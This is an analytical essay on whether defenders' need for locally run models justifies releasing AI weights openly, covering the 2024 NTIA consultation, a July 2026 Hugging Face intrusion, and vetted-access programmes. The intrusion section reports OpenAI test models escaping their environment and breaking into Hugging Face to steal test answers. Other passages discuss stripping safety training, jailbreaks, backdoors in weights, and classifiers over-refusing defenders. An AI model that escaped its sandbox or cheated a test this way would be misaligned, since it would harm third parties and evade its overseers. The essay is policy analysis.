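# The defender access argument for open-weight AI models in cybersecurity

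## What the argument claims and how it was made to the US government in 2024

The defender access argument is a case for letting AI developers publish their models for download. Its advocates, who include security teams, software companies and some government officials, say that people who protect computer systems need models they can run on their own machines, and that the gain to defence makes up for the help attackers get from the same files. Advocates made the argument to the US government in 2024, when it asked the public what it should do about such releases.

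A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine the model's output for a given input. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet under the provider's rules. The provider can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These measures and the refusals that developers train into the model are its safeguards.

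*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, describes the consequences of publishing a model's weights. Users can customise the model in ways its developer never planned. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of new examples, can adapt a model to a language or a specialised task. It can also remove safeguards. NTIA cited a 2023 experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 without spoiling its performance. Users can also run the model on hardware they own or rent, so the developer may see neither their data nor any sign of misuse. The developer cannot take the weights back, because even if a website deletes its copy, people who already have the file can pass it on. Mistral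 AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

A local model runs on the user's own infrastructure, but it does not have to be open-weight. A developer can license weights privately or, as NTIA noted, give them to vetted researchers but not the general public. Whether defenders need local models is therefore a separate question from whether everyone should be able to download the weights.

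### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Defenders need local models to do their work (the need claim).
2. For most defenders, publicly available weights are the realistic way to get one.
3. Open release adds little risk beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow (its marginal risk is low).
4. Defenders gain at least as much from open weights as attackers do (the offset claim).
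5. Governments should therefore not restrict the release of weights.

Without the second premise, a need for local models supports only private licensing. The third and fourth premises can compensate for each other, so the weaker one is, the more the argument depends on the other. A modest gain for defenders is enough to justify open release if it adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do, but if attackers gain a lot, the argument depends almost entirely on the offset claim.

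Both premises also depend on what open-weight models are compared with. The code-hosting platform GitHub (2024) wrote in its submission to NTIA that the government should judge the risks of open weights against those of other AI models, "not counterfactually as if no AI capability exists". The same rule has to hold for benefits, and NTIA applied it to both risks and benefits. It did not count a benefit in favour of openness if closed models delivered it equally well.

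So the comparison that matters is with the best policy short of open release. One candidate is vetted access, under which approved defenders get a closed model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public cannot use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open release is worth 100 units to defenders and 60 to attackers. Against a world without AI, that looks like a good bargain. But if vetted access would give defenders 90 and attackers 20, then moving from vetted access to open release buys 10 units of defence at the price of 40 units of attack. If vetted access reached only a few large firms and gave defenders 40, the same move would buy 60 units for 40, and the advocates would be right. Writing D and A for the gains to defence and attack, the argument requires that

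D(open) − D(alternative) ≥ A(open) − A(alternative).

Nobody can measure either side in such units, but the inequality is still a useful check on evidence, because a finding that open-weight models help defenders covers only one of its four terms.

GitHub took its view of marginal risk from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who proposed a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to automated searches for software flaws and rated the marginal risk as low. Attackers already had fuzzers, programs that feed unexpected input to software to make it fail, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins.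 The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open-weight models. They also doubted that providers of hosted models could reliably detect this misuse, because people also search for flaws for legitimate reasons.

This supports the third premise, but the evidence is narrow and now old. It covers finding flaws but not writing malware, which Kapoor and colleagues said needs its own analysis. It also rests on their stated assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the offence-defence balance (whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, all things considered) will not shift dramatically as models improve. The last assumption is now more doubtful. Google's threat analysts have since seen adversaries use AI to increase the scale, speed and sophistication of their operations, according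 to testimony for a June 2026 hearing of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), although the testimony concerned AI in general and not open weights. The method cannot support the offset claim because, as its designers pointed out, it has no way of weighing benefits against risks.

### The NTIA consultation

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights and report back. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) ran the consultation. It published a request for comment in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, with a deadline of 27 March. The request covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to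 security. Among several dozen questions, NTIA asked how hostile actors could use public weights, how public weights could improve security, and how far open-source software was a fair analogy. NTIA counted 332 written comments and published its report in July.

NTIA covers cyber defence in two paragraphs of the report's *Public Safety* chapter. It first argues that open-weight models let firms and researchers work on potentially sensitive data without sending it to a third party. It adds that users can adapt a model to one setting, for instance through quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less computing power. NTIA reasoned that, with the lower cost, a wider range of people could use AI to secure their systems.

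In the second paragraph, which covers models that are good at attacking, NTIA argued that the skills for breaking into a system also serve to secure it, and that open-weight models could help defenders find and fix hidden flaws at scale. It added that "parity of licit access" matters for adversary emulation, in which defenders imitate a real attacker's methods against their own network. If advanced foreign attackers work with such models, a team without them cannot imitate those attackers accurately. NTIA cautioned readers to set these benefits in context, since many developers do their most effective cyber defence research internally.

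The one-sentence caveat bears directly on the offset claim because in-house research needs no public weights. The more of the best defensive work happens in-house, the less of AI's defensive value can be attributed to open release. NTIA's other points support local models more strongly than public ones. A privately licensed model run locally also keeps data on site, and its user could specialise it for a task if the licence allowed. Vetted access would give approved teams parity. Public weights add reach, because a small team can get them without applying for access or negotiating a contract.

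NTIA's evidence was thin. The only defensive model it named was SecurityBERT, a privacy-preserving threat detector designed to be light enough to run on internet-connected devices. NTIA acknowledged in a footnote that SecurityBERT is far too small to be a dual-use foundation model, but suggested that its abilities "may be indicative" of what larger models can do. Elsewhere in the report, however, NTIA had decided to count only benefits that differ from those of smaller models, such as those under 10 billion parameters. That test excludes SecurityBERT, which, if anything, suggests that some defenders can get private threat detection from a small model outside the report's scope.

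The citations for finding flaws at scale are odder. NTIA listed six papers on subjects such as fake news, watermarks in generated text and the erasure of concepts from a model, and none is about finding flaws in ordinary software. This may be a mistake, since the next footnote repeats the same list under a sentence about AI safety research, where it fits much better. The claim was reasonable in July 2024, but NTIA did not document it, although more relevant work was available. Two notes earlier, NTIA had cited a paper on using language models as fuzzers, and Kapoor and colleagues had pointed to a project that used such models to extend OSS-Fuzz, a popular fuzzing tool.

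### What supporters told NTIA

GitHub noted that public weights let organisations train a model further on private data that they may not share with outsiders, but it made this point about market competition and government use, not security teams. Its security argument was that a state hoarding undisclosed software flaws for its own attacks has a harder time when many independent researchers are searching, because they find the same flaws and prompt maintainers to issue fixes. GitHub conceded that malicious use of public weights poses some marginal risk, and that individuals and non-state groups, who may be unable to build such models themselves, could benefit. It concluded that the available evidence did not justify restrictions.

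Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), of the US think tank New America, judged in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks. Their section on cybersecurity benefits is almost entirely about open-source software. They write that independent researchers can examine the code and report flaws, that other developers can repair abandoned programs, and that the Defense Department relies heavily on open-source components. This evidence applies to AI only to the extent that weights resemble code, and Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, pointed out important differences between the two.

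The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the US government's work on the security of open-source software. Two of its officials, Cable and Black, summarised the agency's submission in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source Software*. They compared open-weight models with dual-use security tools, which both defenders and attackers can use. After decades of debate, they wrote, the "general consensus among the security community" is that publishing such tools helps defenders more than it harms them, partly because attackers will often get the tools anyway.

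This is nearly the full offset claim, and it comes from an agency with long experience of the matter. It rests on professional judgement rather than measurement, and it depends heavily on the remark about attackers, because the precedent would be weaker if they could not otherwise obtain a comparable model. Cable and Black expected malicious users to get around many protections, and they put more trust in software built from the start to resist common classes of flaw.

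Only one supporter seems to have estimated how far the advantages to defenders outweigh the risks from attackers. In Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response*, a small group put the ratio at roughly 100 to 1, "considering the financial surface area that needs to be defended". This estimate is weak evidence because the value of what needs protecting is a poor guide to how much a model helps to protect it.

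Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used platform for sharing models, made its own version of the need claim. It told NTIA that local hosting gives users full control over a model and its inputs, and lets them avoid sending data to third parties. It also warned that the filters on hosted models can block good-faith researchers by mistake, a complaint that became more persuasive after the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. In 2024 the company was writing about privacy and research in general and did not focus on security teams. It acknowledged that local use is harder to monitor, and recommended gated access as a compromise, with an organisation granting the weights to people who have a well-founded project. This is an alternative to the second premise.

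Hugging Face also said that open weights can be riskier than hosted access when three conditions are met: attackers need a kind of fine-tuning that the hosted service does not offer, their misuse is easy to detect automatically, and the hosted safeguards withstand basic evasion. The marginal risk of open release therefore grows as hosted safeguards improve, even if the open-weight models stay the same.

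### NTIA's decision

NTIA weighed restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) had urged the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA instead recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". The government would collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and act if the risks grew. This evidence would include the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observed that the bar for intervening was high, because NTIA wanted the marginal risks to "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit" first.

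Advocates got the conclusion they wanted, but NTIA did not endorse the offset claim. It wrote that models were changing too fast for anyone to conclude whether open weights carry more marginal risk than benefit, either overall or for individual trade-offs. It listed as an open question whether open weights "bolster offensive cyber attacks more than propel cyber defense research." NTIA declined to restrict them because it had too little evidence to justify doing so, and because a ban would have cut off research that could supply that evidence. It also recognized that waiting was risky, because the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models, when no one could recall them.

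## Why security teams say they need models they can run themselves

In 2024, the claim that security teams need models they can run themselves rested mostly on reasoning about what defenders might want. Since July 2026, its advocates have also been able to point to an intrusion at Hugging Face, where a downloaded model helped the investigators and hosted models did not.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

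Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its production systems through the software that processes datasets. The agent collected passwords and access keys and used them to move through several internal systems over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with public models or datasets.

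AI also helped to catch the intruder. Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts led the team to the break-in. Detection took longer than the disclosure suggests. Hugging Face later published a forensic report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a summary by the technology firm noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent was active from 9 to 13 July, and several monitoring tools produced warnings that nobody ranked as urgent or connected during the attack.

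The team then had to use a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the agent had done. It first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the forensic report identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

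So the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. They used it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They also used it to decode the agent's disguised messages; a plain search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face said the analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and that no attacker data or credentials left its systems.

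On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were two of its own models. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters switched off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its vetted access programme for defenders. In a later technical report, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

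The programmer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting defence. It is good evidence that security teams need models they can run themselves, because a capable team tried hosted models first in a real emergency and could not use them. But it is one incident, described mainly by the victim, and Hugging Face did not explain how it arrived at the comparison between hours and days.

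The case also provides little evidence about the offset claim. The attacker was a set of closed models inside their developer's research network, so the case doesn't show how much open weights add to an attacker's abilities. And one defender's success can't show that defenders as a group gain more than attackers do.

Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a local model before an incident, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, went further and cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. His argument supports looser safeguards on hosted models, which would mean fewer refusals for defenders and less need for open weights.

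### Reasons for running a model locally

The requests at Hugging Face were blocked at least partly by design. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it screens its models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of hacking. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that harmful ones are less likely to get through. For Claude Fable 5, it made this safety margin much wider than in any earlier release. The classifiers also block ambiguous work, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which attackers and defenders both do. At the end of June, Anthropic added another classifier, which increased the number of harmless requests flagged during routine coding and debugging.

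Defenders can therefore expect refusals as long as a provider judges requests mainly by their content. Vetted access avoids this by checking the customer instead, but it helps only defenders who passed the check before an attack began. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme after the intrusion.

Talos, the threat research arm of the networking company Cisco, calls the time lost to refusals a "safety penalty" and advises security managers to track how often their models refuse. Talos gave no refusal rates of its own, and tracking them would produce evidence that the debate lacks.

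Confidentiality is the older reason, and NTIA accepted it in 2024. The logs of an intrusion can contain working passwords, and sending them to a provider creates another copy to protect. Security teams can avoid this by running a model locally. Providers have also begun to keep more of what customers send. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards.

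Security teams that rely on a hosted model can lose it suddenly. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had invoked national security export controls, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, though Anthropic maintained that other public models could find the same software flaws. The controls ended on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

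The two models were three days old when the order came, so few defenders can have depended on them, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But approved defenders also lost Mythos 5, the less restricted version that Anthropic had reserved for them. A group of US organisations got it back first, after government approval on 26 June. Vetted access therefore solves the problem of refusals but doesn't guarantee continued access, especially for defenders outside the United States. A team that already has a model's weights can keep working through such an order. Talos also warns that a provider can update a hosted model without notice and break a procedure that worked the day before.

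Local models also appeal to teams that want to adapt a model to their own work. A bank could train one further on its own incident records without sharing them with anyone else. Cisco built Antares, a family of small models, specifically to find where a known type of vulnerability occurs in a large body of code. Given a description of the weakness, Antares searches the code, opens likely files, tries a different approach when a search fails, and produces a ranked list of files for a person to check. The two released models have about 350 million and 1 billion parameters, small enough to run locally. The Hugging Face case is not an example of this kind of adaptation, since the team used a ready-made version of GLM-5.2.

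Cisco tested Antares on 500 such tasks and reported that it beat about a dozen larger models. According to SiliconANGLE, an evaluation cost less than $1 with Antares, about $12.50 with GLM-5.2 (the strongest open-weight model in the test) and $141 with GPT-5.5 (the strongest closed one). Antares finished in about an hour, while GPT-5.5 took four and a half hours. These differences matter to a university or a charity that wants to check every change to its code. But Cisco designed both the models and the benchmark, and the task is narrow. Antares does not write fixes, and Cisco says security teams still need their other tools and expert review.

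Cisco's Antares models are an awkward example for advocates of unrestricted release. Cisco describes the two models as open-weight, but it vets the people who ask for them and is withholding its strongest version because a tool that finds bugs can also help to exploit them, as The Next Web reported in *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs* (2026). A defender who passes the check gets a cheap, private, specialised model, which is most of what security teams say they need, without Cisco having to give it to everyone.

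### Hardware and supply-chain risk

Large models do not offer the savings that small ones do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights alone need roughly 375 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary workstation has. Talos warns that the necessary chips can take months to obtain and that most security teams lack the staff to run such a system. It also notes that Hugging Face could change models quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business. Most attack victims would struggle to do the same.

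Talos discusses several ways around this. A team can rent computing capacity from a cloud company and run a model of its choice there without the provider's refusals, although dedicated capacity is often scarce. It can also keep a hosted model for everyday work and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model it controls. More speculatively, Talos suggests that firms in an industry could jointly pay for and govern a shared model. Renting and sharing are cheaper but give up some confidentiality, so they may suit a team worried mainly about refusals better than one worried mainly about its data.

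Downloading a model carries its own risk, because the file may not be what it appears to be. In May 2026 CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* described a Hugging Face page that posed as an official OpenAI project and delivered password-stealing software. The page reached the top of the site's trending list before it was removed. It claimed to offer a privacy filter, a tool that a careful organisation might want to run locally.

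Hugging Face's Safetensors format for storing model weights prevents a file from running hidden code when someone loads it. It does not protect against harmful behaviour that a developer has trained into the weights, such as a backdoor that makes the model act differently when its input contains a certain phrase. A defender who gives a model access to logs, passwords and servers therefore has to trust whoever trained it.

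### Who is making the case in 2026

Hugging Face had argued for openness in April, three months before the intrusion, in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). It published the piece after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws. Hugging Face argued that this ability came from a whole system, including computing power and specialised software around the model, and that others could build comparable systems, perhaps with smaller models. It said open models and tools would then narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, because they would give more than a few rich organisations the abilities that attackers can reach. It also said that security staff can inspect an open system, train it on their own data and decide which actions need human approval.

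Some of this supports open software more than open weights, because a team could read the code around a model and the record of its actions even if the model were privately licensed. The point about the gap is closer to the offset claim, but it assumes that attackers will get these abilities anyway. If they would not, open release gives the abilities to attackers and defenders alike.

After the intrusion, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". Forlini noted that Delangue's business depends on open-source AI and that he has long opposed restrictions on it.

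Talos wants "operational sovereignty", meaning that the organisation using a model, not the vendor, has the final say over what the model may do. It objects to safeguards only when outsiders impose them. This need does not depend on public weights, since a private licence could give the customer the same control. Talos also claims that open-weight models have closed most of the gap with closed models in reasoning ability, so defenders who use closed models now put up with refusals for little extra skill. Cisco, which owns Talos, sells security products and publishes its own models, so it too stands to gain if customers take this advice.

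The largest group of advocates is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker NVIDIA launched on 27 July with well over a hundred partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, NVIDIA asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns that blanket restrictions would weaken defence and leave countries dependent on a few closed providers. It concedes that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards, but argues that closed models carry such risks too and that keeping weights private does not stop determined attackers. These points are true, but whether they offset the risks of open models depends on how much risk each kind of release adds, and NVIDIA offers no estimate.

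NVIDIA's main example is the Hugging Face intrusion, but it slightly overstates the model's role, saying that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack "and contain the intrusion". Hugging Face credited the model with the forensic analysis. NVIDIA, Amazon and Microsoft have clear commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells the chips that local models run on and Amazon and Microsoft rent out the computers. Much of what the partners are contributing is software for controlling and checking AI agents, which defenders could also use with closed models.

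Support for open weights extends beyond the companies that depend on them. A few days before the launch, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed a letter backing open-weight AI. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, while Anthropic did not sign.

### Dependence on Chinese models

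The security researcher Joshua Saxe makes a different case in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He argues that defenders have real advantages in an AI race because they outnumber attackers, own more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He wants the best closed models to be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He thinks attackers would avoid relying on these models for fear of detection, which would give defenders "an unfair advantage".

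On cyber defence alone, this is a better argument for monitored hosted models than for open weights. Saxe accepts that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers more capability where their use can't be monitored. He supports them anyway, mainly because American laboratories are abandoning that market to Chinese ones. He asks readers to imagine that models under the indirect control of the Chinese government did 80% of the AI work in liberal democracies and ran commands on their servers. He judges that this danger "dramatically outweighs" the help to attackers.

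Saxe adds a benefit that the offset claim leaves out. It is a serious consideration, but he doesn't estimate how likely such control is or how much harm it would do. He also argues that restriction cannot stop capable models from spreading. If attackers can already download an equally skilled Chinese model, an American one adds little for them. That reasoning does not apply to an American model that is more capable than what attackers can already get.

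In the Hugging Face case, an American company under attack from American models turned to a Chinese one, GLM-5.2, which shows how near this dependence already is. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, uses the case to argue against banning Chinese models. He grants that they could contain backdoors, but argues that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the hosted models that had failed it. That is an overstatement, because Hugging Face could still have used American open-weight models. Its disclosure doesn't compare GLM-5.2 with an American alternative, so it is unclear whether one would have been good enough.

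The US government has adopted the competitive argument. At the Black Hat security conference, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to make American open-source AI the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. He stressed its value to start-ups and developers who might otherwise lack access to advanced systems. The administration has also argued that open models let companies and governments use AI without sending sensitive information to a provider, a similar argument to one NTIA made in 2024.

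On the day Cairncross spoke, the White House told developers that it would leave open-weight models out of its new voluntary testing programme. The programme gives security agencies up to 30 days before a model's wider release to examine its ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. The government will therefore need another way to learn, before release, what the open models it is promoting could do for an attacker.

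## Why critics say open weights help attackers more, and what they offer defenders instead

Critics of open release mostly accept that AI helps defenders. But they think attackers gain more than defenders do from a model that anyone can download, and they argue that defenders can get most of the benefit without open weights.

### What a developer gives up at release

Critics first argue that developers have less control over open-weight models than over hosted ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can repair these models for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version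 and hope that people switch, and attackers have good reason to keep the old one.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not solve the problem. Withers, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, told NTIA that safety training has largely failed to remove a model's underlying abilities. It makes the model less likely to use them, and anyone with the weights can reverse that at low cost. He added that new techniques may reveal dangerous abilities only after release, when nobody can recall the model.

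De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that request limits and usage monitoring also stop working once people run a model independently, and that investigators then struggle to link an attack to the model behind it. This weakens one of the advocates' arguments. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open-weight models, but such evidence would be hard to collect even if the practice were common.

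The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in its investigation, on offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The models' safeguards differ, but the test doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, since GLM-5.2's lack of refusals also made it useful to Hugging Face.

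Attackers can customise a model too. In April 2024 Withers wrote that sophisticated offensive abilities had yet to appear, partly because public training data contains few exploits or records of how people develop them. He expected that states with private collections of such material could use it to train an open-weight model further. Sophisticated offensive abilities have since appeared, as OpenAI's models showed in July 2026, but private data could still give attackers the same kind of advantage that a bank gets from training a model on its own incident records.

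### Why equal access may not bring equal benefit

An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes on every machine. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Saxe is more optimistic. He argues that AI adds little for skilled attackers because they can already get into any organisation they choose by traditional means. Defenders, he says, are losing, so they have a strong motive to adopt AI quickly.

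Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to work through this disagreement. They name the factors that determine whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. A hypothetical open-weight model that can find two flaws illustrates how these factors work in cybersecurity. One flaw is in a web browser that updates itself. The other is in an industrial controller, a small computer that runs pumps or valves and that its owner rarely updates.

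The effect of releasing a model depends largely on what attackers and defenders would have without it. Many skilled people already search popular browsers for flaws, so some attackers would probably find this one anyway, and the browser's maker can afford its own security team and the best closed models. Fewer outsiders study the controller, so a public model could help more there, both for an attacker and for a small manufacturer without its own researchers.

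People also need to be able to use a model's output. Modern browsers have several layers of protection, so turning a flaw into a working attack takes considerable skill unless the model can do that as well. An attacker who wants to damage a factory has to reach the controller and understand the process it runs, though stopping the factory may take less. Among defenders, a browser maker has engineers who can act on a report the same day, while a small water utility may have nobody to do so.

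Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people skilled enough to use published knowledge but not to have produced it themselves. Publication helps these people most, and published weights are especially valuable to those who cannot afford to train a model. This limits Saxe's point about skilled attackers, because even if elite teams gain little, moderately skilled attackers could gain a lot, and there are presumably more of them.

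A fix has to exist. A code change normally removes the browser's flaw completely. But the controller's maker may have stopped supporting it, or the repair may need new hardware. In either case, the owner can only isolate the machine from the network.

Finally, the fix has to reach users. The browser's maker can send it to most of them within days, although an attacker may strike during the patch gap, the time between a fix appearing in public source code and reaching users in a release. Factory owners have to test the controller's update, plan a shutdown and perhaps send a technician to each site, and some will never install it.

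So the same release may help defenders more with browsers and attackers more with controllers, possibly for years. Attackers can also choose their targets, so if a model makes browsers safer and controllers easier to break into, they can move to controllers, and an average over all software would hide the damage.

Advocates can answer that another developer will soon release an equally capable model. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this aside and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible advice for a research community but less useful to a government that cannot bind developers abroad. Saxe observes that stopping the spread of such models would take a level of cooperation that the United States and China have not achieved on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

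### The limits of the software analogy

The two CISA officials' 2024 comparison with open-source security tools rests on experience with software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that disclosing such flaws often helps defenders. Programmers can usually fix a flaw with a patch within weeks, and automatic updates make the patch easy to distribute. Attackers might well have found the flaw without the disclosure. But Shevlane and Dafoe object that AI researchers adopted this conclusion without checking that the same conditions hold for AI.

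Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for doubt is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are much harder to patch than code. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. This reasoning applies to phishing and impersonation, but it fits much of this debate poorly. A model that searches code for flaws is aimed at digital systems, which Shevlane and Dafoe consider the easiest kind to repair at scale.

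Critics have a better reason for doubt, which is that publishing a capable model gives both attackers and defenders a way to keep finding new flaws, and no patch ends that. When a researcher publishes a single flaw, both groups learn about it, but it stops being useful to attackers wherever people install the patch. Metasploit falls somewhere in between, because it stays useful for years but mostly against known flaws that already have patches.

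Withers adds that open-source code becomes safer when outsiders read and repair it, but nobody can read a model's weights that way or easily isolate a fault in them. He thinks the greater risk is what people do with a model that works as intended. He does not oppose all open release, and he counts self-hosting among its benefits because it protects customers from third-party access and provider outages. He suggests that the United States could encourage the spread of models near or slightly ahead of their Chinese equivalents but discourage the spread of its most advanced ones.

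### Giving defenders a head start

That suggestion is close to the critics' main alternative, which is to keep the strongest models closed for a time and give them to defenders first. Security researchers already handle individual flaws this way, usually telling the software's maker before the public. OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019, when it held back the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 and called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

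OpenAI's April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), argues for getting advanced AI tools to trusted defenders quickly. OpenAI expects that advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly become available worldwide, and it wants the United States and its allies to use their temporary lead to fix weaknesses before malicious actors catch up. OpenAI's October policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026), describes the present as a "defender's window".

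The argument supports delaying open release, not banning it permanently. The benefit of a delay depends on the capability lag and on how many fixes reach users in that time. With a lead of a few months, a browser maker can find a flaw, fix it and update nearly everyone. A factory controller serviced every three years will still be exposed when the lead runs out. The lead therefore helps most with the software that open release endangers least, although it also gives factory owners a warning and some time to isolate their machines.

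### How vetted access works

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. In June it added about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The first agreements included confidentiality terms because partners feared that attackers would target them. The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that Anthropic later let partners share findings with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers or the public, subject to the usual disclosure rules.

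In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing and an earlier scheme for individual customers with a single Cyber Verification Program. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work". Approved users get the company's most capable models, including Mythos, with fewer blocks. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary by the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, describes three tiers with increasingly strict identity checks and security requirements. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic says independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply for it. Penetration testing, or authorised break-ins, requires Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. The third tier is Specialized Access.

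OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who verify their identity get fewer refusals on existing models. Those who provide further proof that they are defenders can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that a version of GPT-5.6 followed in August, when many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

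Both companies monitor approved users. Anthropic keeps data from every Mythos-class model for 30 days, even for customers whose earlier agreements said it would store nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Staff can read a conversation only if the system flags it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing, and a tamper-proof log records each access. OpenAI's action plan calls for identity checks, legal declarations, abuse reporting and monitoring that increase with the model's capability, and OpenAI can downgrade or remove a user's access.

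The published results are hard to interpret. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch what the models find. Security technologist Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about that, and some of those models are open-weight, keeping Mythos closed gives defenders little extra time.

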